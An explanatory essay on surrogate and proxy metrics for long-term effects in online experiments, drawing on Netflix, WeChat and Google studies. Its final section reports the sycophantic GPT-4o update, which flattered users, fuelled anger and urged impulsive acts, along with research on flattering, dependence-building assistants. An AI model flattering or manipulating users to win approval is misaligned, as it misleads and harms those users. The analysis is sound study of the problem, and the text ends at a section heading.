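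If the extra activity does slight harm, a common cause can hide it. Suppose that people who open the news app on four days in the first week still open it on four days a week in the sixth month, and people who start with two days stay at two, because their interest in news doesn't change. In the past data, each extra day in the first week then predicts one extra day a week in the sixth month. But suppose that each day someone opens the app only because of a notification makes them tire of it and reduces their later use by 0.2 days a week. A notification that adds 0.03 days in the first week would then have a forecast gain of 0.03 days a week and an actual loss of 0.006.

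In this example, the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through early use. The criterion still fails because, among people with the same early use, those who were treated are less interested in news on average. Some of them needed a reminder to reach that level of use.

Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the company randomizes who gets the notification, not how often people open the app. Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, allow for hidden causes that affect both the short-term and long-term outcomes. They correct for these causes by measuring several short-term outcomes in sequence and making assumptions about how earlier ones affect later ones. The company then has to defend those assumptions instead of the original one.

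Even if the surrogate causes the outcome and the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, the treatment may raise the surrogate among people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose the news app replaces some of its long articles with short ones. The surrogate is the number of articles a subscriber reads each week, and the outcome is how many months they stay subscribed.

| | Share of subscribers | Change in articles a week | Months gained per extra article | Change in months |
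|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual readers | 80% | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Keen readers | 20% | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | | +1.4 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

The average number of articles rises by

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4,

while the average subscription changes by

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04 months.

Reading more lengthens subscriptions in both groups, and the change affects subscriptions only through reading. Yet the company would predict a gain of 1.4 × 0.28, or about 0.39 months, if it multiplied the average change in reading by the average value of an article. This calculation omits the covariance, which must be added to the product of the averages to get the average of the product. Here the covariance is −0.43, because reading falls among the people whose subscriptions it extends most, so the actual effect is an average loss of about 0.04 months.

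If the company can identify keen readers beforehand, it can include that information in X, predict the outcome separately for each group and get the correct answer of −0.04. It cannot do so if the difference is hidden, as when some people subscribe mainly for the long articles but otherwise look like everyone else. It helps to check whether the surrogate falls in any group of especially loyal or valuable users, even when the overall average rises.

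### Changes that continue after the test

The surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course, because the course's lasting effects can all pass through what people have learned or earned by the time researchers measure the surrogates. But most product changes are permanent. Surrogates measured after two weeks of evening notifications cannot capture the effects of notifications sent in the following months, even if they perfectly capture the effects of the first two weeks. So the treatment still affects the outcome among people with the same surrogate values, which violates surrogacy.

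In this situation, the surrogate index estimates the effect of a change that the company withdraws at the end of the test, as Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show. Suppose a new feature adds 1% to people's use of an app each week, and 80% of any extra use carries over to the next week as habit. The effect in week t is

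5 × (1 − 0.8^t) per cent,

which is 1% in the first week, 1.8% in the second and almost 5% after six months. In past data without the feature, extra use fades by a fifth every week. An index based on the second week would therefore predict an effect of 1.8 × 0.8²⁴, or less than 0.01%, in week 26.

Real past data might give a higher forecast, because heavy users tend to stay heavy users for reasons unrelated to habit, which would make extra use look more persistent than it is. The two errors might partly cancel out, but the company couldn't know by how much.

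Two groups of researchers have replaced the standard assumption with assumptions about how people change from one period to the next. Their methods estimate these changes from the experiment itself, separately for people with and without the treatment. In the example, the company sees effects of 1% and 1.8% in the first two weeks, infers that 80% of the extra use carries over from each week to the next, and repeats that step to forecast an effect of 5% in week 26. Small errors grow with each repetition. If chance raised the second week's estimate to 1.9%, the company would infer a carryover of 90% and forecast an effect of 9.4%.

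In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that past treatment affects the future only through people's current surrogates, while future treatment can still have effects of its own. They also assume that the relationship between one period's surrogates and the next period's stays the same over time. Estimating that relationship for every combination of surrogates would take too much data, so they assume it is linear.

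Huang and colleagues tested the method on two experiments in the search function of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. One added shortcuts to recently used mini-programs, which are small apps within WeChat, and followed 1.3 million people for seven weeks. The other showed trending topics in the search box and followed 3.6 million people for 20 weeks. In both, the outcome was how many days a week a person searched. The researchers forecast the later weeks from the earlier ones and compared these forecasts with those from constant extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

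| Experiment | Weeks of data used | Bias: surrogates | Bias: constant extrapolation | Mean squared error: surrogates | Mean squared error: constant extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-programs | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Mini-programs | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| Mini-programs | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Trending topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
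| Trending topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Trending topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The surrogate method had much less bias in every case. With only two weeks of data on the mini-programs, its forecast for the seventh week was about 5% above the measured effect. However, its mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation, was higher than that of constant extrapolation in five of the six comparisons. Huang and colleagues say in their introduction that the method reduces bias without increasing this error, which does not fit these results. When discussing the second experiment, they acknowledge the higher variance but consider it acceptable in exchange for less bias. It may be acceptable for a company that averages over many forecasts, but a company deciding on a single change has to rely on one forecast that may be far off.

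The trending topics also show how much a forecast can depend on the length of the test. Their effect fluctuated for seven weeks without a clear downward trend, then declined, and WeChat decided not to release the feature. The forecasts in the table used at least eight weeks of data, so they do not show that an ordinary two-week test would have predicted the decline.

Tran and colleagues avoid the assumption of linearity by using methods from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions whose rewards may come later. They describe each person by a state s, such as how long they have been a customer and how often they use the service. The value of a state is the outcome expected in this period plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

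q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ E[q(s′, a)].

Here, a is 1 if the person always has the treatment and 0 if they never do, y is the outcome in this period, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. The long-run effect is the average of

(1 − γ) × [q(s, 1) − q(s, 0)]

over people's starting states. It is a weighted average of the effects in all future periods, not the effect on one particular date. In the example of the new feature, it would be about 4.2% if γ were 0.95 a week.

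The method needs no past data, but it relies on the Markov assumption that a person's next state depends only on their current state and treatment. The treatment's effect on changes from one state to the next must also stay the same over time. Overall use can rise or fall, as long as it does so equally in both groups.

Tran and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a video streaming service and of sepsis treatment. With just two periods of data, its estimates generally matched the true effect of a permanent treatment, while the surrogate index estimated only the effect of one period of treatment. But when they hid a part of the state that influenced later changes, their method became severely biased and understated the benefit. Its estimates also became much more variable when the experiment contained very few people in some of the states that mattered. They did not test the method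 on a real long-term experiment.

Both problems would affect the news app. After two weeks, one reader may enjoy the evening notification while another is getting tired of it, although both open the app equally often. If the company measures only use, these readers appear to be in the same state, and the Markov assumption fails. A survey could help distinguish them, but a two-week test includes nobody in the state that readers reach after six months of notifications. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust fully to extra ads, so a forecast from the first two weeks would have depended almost entirely on assuming that later changes would follow the same pattern.

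## Building and testing surrogates from past experiments

Before a company can forecast with a surrogate, it has to learn how the surrogate relates to the long-term outcome, either by comparing users or by comparing the results of past experiments.

### Comparing users or comparing experiments

Suppose the news app's makers want to know how much reading an extra article in the first two weeks raises the chance that someone stays subscribed. Readers with plenty of free time read 20 articles, and 90% of them still subscribe a year later. Busy readers read five, and 60% of them still subscribe. Across these users, each extra article is associated with a subscription rate 2 percentage points higher. But a catchier headline that gets everyone to open one more article doesn't give them more free time, so the makers have no reason to expect it to raise the rate by 2 points.

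This is confounding, and it affects almost any comparison of active users with less active ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants broadly expected it on their own platforms, and that those from media companies questioned whether anyone could ever eliminate it. Adjusting for known differences between users does not reliably help, and at Pandora the adjustment moved the estimates further from the experiment's result.

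Past experiments avoid the problem because they assigned each change to readers at random. The makers plot each experiment's effect on subscriptions against its effect on articles read, then fit a line through the points. If changes that add one article per reader typically raise subscriptions by 0.3 points, the makers should forecast 0.3 points for the headline.

As with the surrogate index, direct effects on the outcome can make that forecast wrong. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the slope of the line still measures the part of the effect that passes through the proxy, as long as the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy. This condition fails if the changes that add the most articles also annoy readers the most.

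Participants in the workshop broadly preferred surrogates learned from experiments, but many companies have too few long experiments to learn from. A surrogate with ten components needs at least ten long experiments, and usually far more because each result is noisy. Companies without enough experiments have to build surrogates from comparisons of users instead. Two organisations at the workshop reported that surrogates built this way led to much the same release decisions as the long-term outcomes. A biased surrogate can still lead to the same decisions if, for instance, it exaggerates every effect but gets the direction right.

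### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest published check of such a surrogate comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 treatment groups, or arms, from tests of the algorithms that personalise what members see. The outcome was a daily measurement averaged over the first 63 days, and the surrogate predicted that average from the same measurement on each of the first 14 days.

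Netflix learned the weights for the 14 days by comparing users. One version used the same people's behaviour in the 63 days before the test, and another used data from a similar test. Both gave nearly the same forecasts, and on average neither was too high or too low.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the forecast and the 63-day result would have led to the same decision. The invented figures below, for 1,000 arms, illustrate their three measures. For simplicity, the company releases a change if its gain is statistically significant.

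| | Surrogate favours release | Surrogate does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63-day result favours release | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| 63-day result does not | 14 | 906 | 920 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Consistency is the share of arms on which the surrogate and the 63-day result agree, 958 out of 1,000, or about 96%. Precision is the share of release decisions based on the surrogate that the 63-day result supports, 52 out of 66, or 79%. Recall is the share of changes worth releasing based on the 63-day result that would also be released based on the surrogate, 52 out of 80, or 65%.

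Netflix's own figures were about 95% for consistency, 79% for precision and 65% for recall. Consistency is the least informative, because most changes have no detectable effect. In the table, a rule that never released anything would be 92% consistent. Netflix's consistency figure also looks slightly too high. The surrogate showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms and the 63-day result showed none in about 79%, so the two must have differed in at least 7.5% of arms.

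Relying on the surrogate would never have led Netflix to release a change that had done significant harm by day 63. It would have missed about a third of the good changes (a recall of 65%), but Zhang and colleagues argue that this is worth accepting. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. The calculation assumes that the extra tests cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones, so a company short of ideas would gain much less.

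The test was also somewhat easier than forecasting the future, because the 14 days that Netflix used for the prediction make up 22% of the 63-day average. If luck put unusually keen viewers in a treatment group, both the forecast and the result would be too high, and this shared error would make them agree. The 63 days are also short compared with the year that Pandora's listeners needed to adjust to extra ads.

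Netflix's surrogate was an autosurrogate, meaning it used only early values of the outcome itself. Workshop participants broadly agreed that more elaborate surrogates often fail to improve on this. If an autosurrogate already leads to the right decision nearly every time, there is little room for improvement. It also reflects every way a change has affected the outcome so far, while a model based on clicks and searches might miss some. However, participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome would, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

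They also identified cases in which an autosurrogate does poorly:

- It may not exist. A test shorter than a month has no obvious early version of the share of people who use a service each month.
- The outcome may be rare, like booking a holiday, so that early signs of interest are more informative than early bookings.
- Revenue may rise in the short term at the expense of engagement, as it did with Bing's ranking bug.
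- The product may be new or radically changed.

### When chance looks like a relationship

Experiments give a company only estimates of true effects, and the chance errors in the estimates for the proxy and the outcome are usually related. If the treatment group happens to contain more keen readers than the control group, the estimated effects on clicks and subscriptions will both be too high.

The workshop paper suggests showing this by randomly reshuffling who was in which group in past experiments, so that the true effects are all zero. The estimated effects on two metrics will still be correlated across these placebo experiments if the metrics are correlated among users.

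Shared errors can even reverse the sign of a relationship. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which can raise clicks and reduce purchases even though people who click more tend to buy more. Suppose that, across many experiments, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.2 with the true effects on purchases. The true slope is −0.2, so more clicks mean fewer purchases. If the errors in the estimated click effects also have a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.6 with the errors in the purchase effects, the company will calculate a slope of

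(−0.2 + 0.6) / (1 + 1) = +0.2.

It would then conclude that more clicks mean more purchases. Adding experiments of the same size would not help, because the estimated slope would only get closer to +0.2. Larger experiments would help, because errors shrink as the number of users grows. With three times as many users in each experiment, the slope would be zero, and with ten times as many, about −0.13.

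If the company cannot run larger experiments, it can randomly split the users in each existing experiment into two halves and estimate the click and purchase effects separately in each half. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the errors are independent. The covariance between the estimated click effect in one half and the estimated purchase effect in the other is therefore −0.2, with no contribution from the errors.

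The company also has to calculate the denominator correctly. Each half has only half the users, so the variance of the errors doubles to 2.

| Calculation | Covariance | Variance of click effects | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole experiments | −0.2 + 0.6 | 1 + 1 | +0.20 |
| Clicks from one half, purchases from the other | −0.2 | 1 + 2 | −0.07 |
| The same, with the variance also estimated across halves | −0.2 | 1 | −0.20 |

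An ordinary regression of one half's purchase effects on the other half's click effects restores the correct sign but gives a slope that is too small. To correct the slope, the company divides the covariance between those purchase and click effects by the covariance between the two halves' click effects, which contains no error variance.

Bibaut and colleagues, most of them at Netflix, study three corrections that use the data more efficiently. The simplest is to estimate the variance and covariance of the errors from data on individual users and subtract them. In the example, this gives (0.4 − 0.6)/(2 − 1) = −0.2. This correction works well if the errors behave similarly in every experiment, an assumption that is often reasonable when a company tests small changes on the same population.

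A jackknife does not need that assumption. It splits the data as finely as possible, pairing each user's own data with the effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment, but this takes a lot of computation when there are millions of users.

The remaining correction, limited information maximum likelihood (LIML), rescales the metrics so that their errors are equally large in every direction, then fits the line that minimises the perpendicular distances to the points. In simulations, LIML was more precise than subtraction when experiments were small, but it was badly biased when changes also had direct effects on the outcome, and adding experiments did not remove that bias. Since a company can rarely rule out direct effects, subtraction is usually the safer choice.

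Netflix applied the subtraction method to 96 treatment-control comparisons. When the researchers kept only one million users per experiment, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million, as expected if shared errors were exaggerating the relationship. The correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. However, the researchers measured bias against the corrected result from the full-size experiments, so the 63% figure doesn't account for any error the correction makes at full size.

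*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) extends the same idea to relationships that are not straight lines. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Day and colleagues (2026) at Meta also use experiments as instruments to predict long-term changes in new experiments. An instrument, such as random assignment, changes the proxy for reasons unrelated to what users are like. The Meta model is regularised, which generally means it penalises large weights so that noise in a few experiments does not dominate.

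### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

A proxy that closely follows the long-term outcome can still be useless in a small experiment if its estimated effect is mostly noise. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in one number. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true long-term effect, which equals

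r / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here, r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, "noise" is the variance of the error in the proxy's estimated effect, and "signal" is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, while r and the signal stay the same.

Suppose the news app can choose as its surrogate either early days of use, with an r of 0.9, or clicks, with an r of 0.5. In an experiment with a million users, the noise-to-signal ratio is 8 for days of use and 0.25 for clicks.

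| Users in the experiment | Quality of days of use | Quality of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 100 million | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better proxy in experiments with fewer than about 3.2 million users, and days of use are better in larger ones. A company that chose one proxy for all its experiments would be using the worse one in many of them.

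Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind combine several proxies using weights that change with the size of the experiment. The calculation is the same as for an investor choosing shares, so two proxies that tend to move together should not both get large weights. They fit a statistical model to past experiments to separate variation in the true effects from noise. The noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric, so uncorrected correlations could have greatly overstated how well the proxies track long-term effects.

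They tested the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, choosing the weights on three-quarters of the experiments and evaluating them on the rest. The combined proxy had an average quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a combination with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy. This is an improvement, but a modest one. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a proxy of quality q has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability

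1/2 + arcsin(q)/π.

That is only about 60% for a quality of 0.302. The figure includes many experiments with tiny effects, so a company that releases only statistically significant gains would do better.

The method also assumes that all experiments, including future ones, come from the same population. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their data.

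Zito and colleagues found that more sensitive metrics tended to be less aligned with the north star, so they searched for weighted combinations of metrics that were Pareto optimal. A combination is Pareto optimal if no other combination is more sensitive without being less correlated with the long-term outcome, or the reverse. To find these combinations, they divided sensitivity into narrow bands and looked for the weights with the highest correlation in each band. The company then has to choose one of these combinations, because the method does not determine how much alignment a gain in sensitivity is worth.

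One team built a proxy metric from 300 experiments that each ran for 30 days, then tested it on more than 500 related experiments from the following six months. Testing on later experiments is stricter than holding out some of the original ones, because the product had time to change. The proxy showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the early value of the north star metric. When the later effect on the north star was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 41% for the early value.

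In these experiments, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to a significant later effect, and in other analyses this happened less than 1% of the time. But most of the proxy's extra detections may have been in experiments where the north star never changed significantly. There, the researchers could only check that proxy gains went with north star gains on average. They advise companies to try larger, longer or better-targeted experiments before building a proxy.

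### Using the proxy and the main metric together

A company often measures its north star metric in the same experiment as the proxy, but too imprecisely to rely on. In Chou (2026), *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, the solution is to base the decision on a weighted average,

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star),

where a is between 0 and 1. The best value of a is higher for a well-aligned proxy and falls as the experiment grows, because the north star's estimate becomes more reliable.

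Chou applied this to 15 Netflix experiments with 50 treatment arms, using plays as the north star metric and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Chou also split the experiments in two to check for shared errors, which had little influence on the relationship.

| Users per arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
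| Less than about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size Netflix used. But Chou calculated these returns from relationships estimated in the same 15 experiments, so they do not show how well the weights would work in new ones. Plays are also not a long-term outcome, so the results show how to combine a sensitive metric with a more valuable one, but not whether either predicts members' long-term behavior.

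Chou's simulations also show that relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier as an experiment grows. A change that has no effect on plays will probably still have some effect on clicks, unless the two are perfectly aligned, and that effect is as likely to be positive as negative. A small experiment will usually miss it, but a very large one will almost always detect it, so the chance of wrongly declaring success rises from about 5% towards 50%.

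### Testing PROXIMA's reliability score

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for checking a proxy before a company adopts it:

0.6 × (r + 1)/2 + 0.2 × agreement + 0.2 × (1 − fragility).

In this formula, r is the correlation across experiments between the estimated effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and agreement is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. Fragility is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect. A perfect score is 1.

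Looking at separate groups is a sensible addition, and would have helped in the earlier example of the shorter articles. But results from small groups are noisy, and PROXIMA does not correct for the number of groups it checks, so some of the fragility it finds will be due to chance.

The evidence for the score is weak. Amudala, an independent researcher, had no collection of real experiments, so the study simulated 80 from public data. Fifty were random slices of a single Criteo advertising trial with about 14 million observations. The other 30 used data on 7,176 users of a short-video platform. The best proxies scored 0.80 on the advertising data and 0.62 on the video data. Release decisions based on them agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

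A rule that released everything would have done equally well, because release was the right decision by the long-term outcome in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. The advertising slices tested the same treatment on random samples of the same population, so their true effects should have been almost identical. The correlation of 0.42 between the estimated effects on visits and purchases must therefore have come mostly from shared errors, the problem that splitting experiments is meant to solve.

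Simply choosing the proxy with the highest correlation led to the same proxy and the same decisions as using the score. The data are therefore no evidence that the score picks better proxies, and Amudala acknowledges that it needs testing on a varied collection of real experiments.

### What goes wrong in practice

Surrogates transfer poorly between different kinds of change. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and that it can become outdated even for notifications as they change. At least one participant thought that a broad metric, such as an OEC, could work for several kinds of experiment. Both views may be right if whether a surrogate transfers depends on how the changes work. For example, a surrogate learned from experiments that improved recommendations might apply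 to improvements in search results, because both help people find what they want.

People who know how a new change differs from past ones can therefore improve on the surrogate's forecast. If interviews show that users are already getting tired of a feature, the company should expect a smaller long-term benefit than the surrogate predicts.

A company may also lack suitable experiments even for one kind of change. Teams tend to stop harmful tests early, so a surrogate checked on the remaining tests may predict gains well, but the company has to assume that it predicts losses equally well. Still, participants thought that even a few long experiments were often worth running, because without any, the company cannot check its surrogate at all.

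The confidence intervals can also be too narrow, as they were for the Californian employment programme when the surrogate index used only one quarter of data. If the proxies explain a share R² of the variation between users, the interval shrinks to roughly R times its usual width. If they explain only 4%, an interval of ±1% becomes ±0.2%. Poor proxies can therefore produce the narrowest intervals. These intervals are valid if the surrogate's assumptions hold, but they don't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

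A precise forecast that turns out to be wrong can damage trust. Participants were also sceptical of "black box" surrogates, because a team that sees the forecast fall wants to know which part of its change was responsible. A model with hundreds of variables may remove more confounding, but its result is hard to explain. Many companies therefore prefer a few understandable metrics. For example, *A White Box Framework for Estimating Long-Term Experimental Impact via Short-Term Metrics*, by Toh, Zheng and colleagues at the games platform Roblox, links short-term metrics to the north star through the mechanisms that drive it. An understandable surrogate also makes it easier to notice when a change does not work the way the team assumed when it chose the surrogate.

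Even a good surrogate can stop working once teams are rewarded for raising it. Suppose that in earlier experiments with better articles, each percentage-point increase in the share of users returning on day 7 came with a 0.5-point increase on day 60. A team then starts sending a notification every seventh day, which raises the share returning on day 7 by 4 points. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60, but the nearest notifications arrive on days 56 and 63, so they won't produce that gain unless users have formed a habit of returning.

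Testing the surrogate on older experiments would not have revealed this, because nobody was trying to raise return on day 7 when they took place. Adding the new experiments to the data does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose that half the experiments now improve articles and half add reminders, and that reminders have no effect on day 60. If the effects on day 7 have a variance of 1 for articles and 4 for reminders, and both average zero, the combined slope is

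(0.5 × 1 + 0 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.1.

The surrogate now undervalues better articles by a factor of five and still predicts a gain from reminders. The company would do better to use separate surrogates for the two kinds of change, or to stop rewarding teams for return on day 7.

Zito and colleagues update their proxy's weights every five or six months and recommend checking the proxy with a holdout that receives none of the changes released because of it. If the forecasts for 20 releases add up to a gain of 3% but users with all 20 are only 1% more active than the holdout, either the forecasts were wrong or the changes interact. Part of the gap may be selection, since a company tends to release changes whose test results were high partly by chance. The holdout can't distinguish selection from gaming, but it does measure the combined effect of the releases.

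## AI assistants that users like and that may harm them later

A surrogate can stop working once teams are rewarded for raising it, as with the notification sent every seventh day. A company that makes an AI assistant can also train the product itself to raise a metric. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' approval, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

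GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI adjusted it every few months, partly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes answers to prompts, the company scores the answers with several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

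For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right.

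In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the company adds w times the users' rating to the main score, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w. The flattering answer has the higher total when w is greater than 0.5, even though the honest answer scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, like the Spotify features that did harm only in combination.

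Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems but no test for sycophancy in its release process. It therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and it relied on those results when it decided to release the model.

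The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

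The A/B test shared a weakness with the training because both relied on users' ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings produces a more flattering model, which then does better in a test that counts thumbs-ups. Such a test can show that training improved the ratings, but not whether the ratings were a good target.

### What employees told the New York Times

Reporters at the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested these on users. A version known internally as HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

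OpenAI's account lists patterns of use among its test metrics but does not mention a rise in daily return, so only the four employees are the source for that detail. The detail matters because return visits are usually a better guide to satisfaction than clicks, as at Bing. The reporters also write that the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. The company's spokesperson told them that OpenAI looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

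The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers had only a general sense that something was off. In both accounts, the company put the metrics ahead of the testers' doubts.

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to the reporters, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

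### Would a longer test have helped?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests that the test was too short. OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, puts more weight on what the company failed to measure. The timeline supports this second explanation, because people complained as soon as they got the new model, and the company decided to withdraw it within three days.

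A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault before any user saw the model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. But HH might have kept winning a six-month A/B test that counted approval and return visits. The update is therefore good evidence that approval, and perhaps return visits, can rise when a model gets worse by its maker's own standards, but not that harm takes months to appear. HH was also in general use for too few days to show whether users would eventually have tired of it.

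Slower harm is easier to imagine with GG, which people used for longer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a serious warning, but they are not enough to determine how many crises the chatbot caused. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and nobody had randomly assigned a comparable group to a less flattering version.

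Later in 2025, the metrics again conflicted with expert judgment. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less, and outside psychiatrists judged it to be safer, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

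### Flattering advice

Experiments can show more directly the effects that user approval doesn't capture. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattering advice affects people in conflict with someone else. Two experiments had 1,604 participants in total, and in one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

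A company that chose between the two chatbots by users' approval and intention to return would release the sycophantic one. A longer test would not change that decision unless users noticed that the advice had hurt them, and someone who has lost a friend may blame the friend instead. But the company could find the problem on the first day if it asked users whether they planned to apologise. The experiments measured only intentions, so they do not show how many people would have apologised.

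Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, a person might ask Claude at every step what to say to a partner and send its messages word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common in discussions of relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

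This finding comes from the company that makes the assistant, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But only some users rate their conversations, and a transcript does not show what happened to the users afterwards. A user may copy out a message because they have thought about it and agree with every word.

Rare harm of this kind hardly affects an average. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is severely disempowering and that such conversations are 10 percentage points more likely to get a thumbs-up. An update that doubled their number would raise the overall thumbs-up rate by 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 percentage points. That change would be too small to notice, and it would count as a slight gain.

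### Better practice, worse exams

In education, the immediate measure and the one that matters can differ within a single afternoon. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., PNAS, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. In mathematics classes, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes. Then they all took an exam without help.

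| | Practice score, compared with no chatbot | Exam score, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often relied on it for answers instead of working them out. The tutor version had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, along with information from teachers about common mistakes. These additions largely removed the harm.

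A school that used practice scores to decide whether to introduce either chatbot would have concluded that both improved learning, when neither did, but it would have correctly identified the better of the two. A proxy metric can therefore rank two versions correctly and still be wrong about whether either is better than no assistant. This is a problem for companies that make assistants, because their A/B tests usually compare one version with another and seldom with having no assistant.

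The exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment does not measure how much students had forgotten by the end of the year. The researchers saw the harm quickly because they took the chatbot away and tested what students could do alone.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

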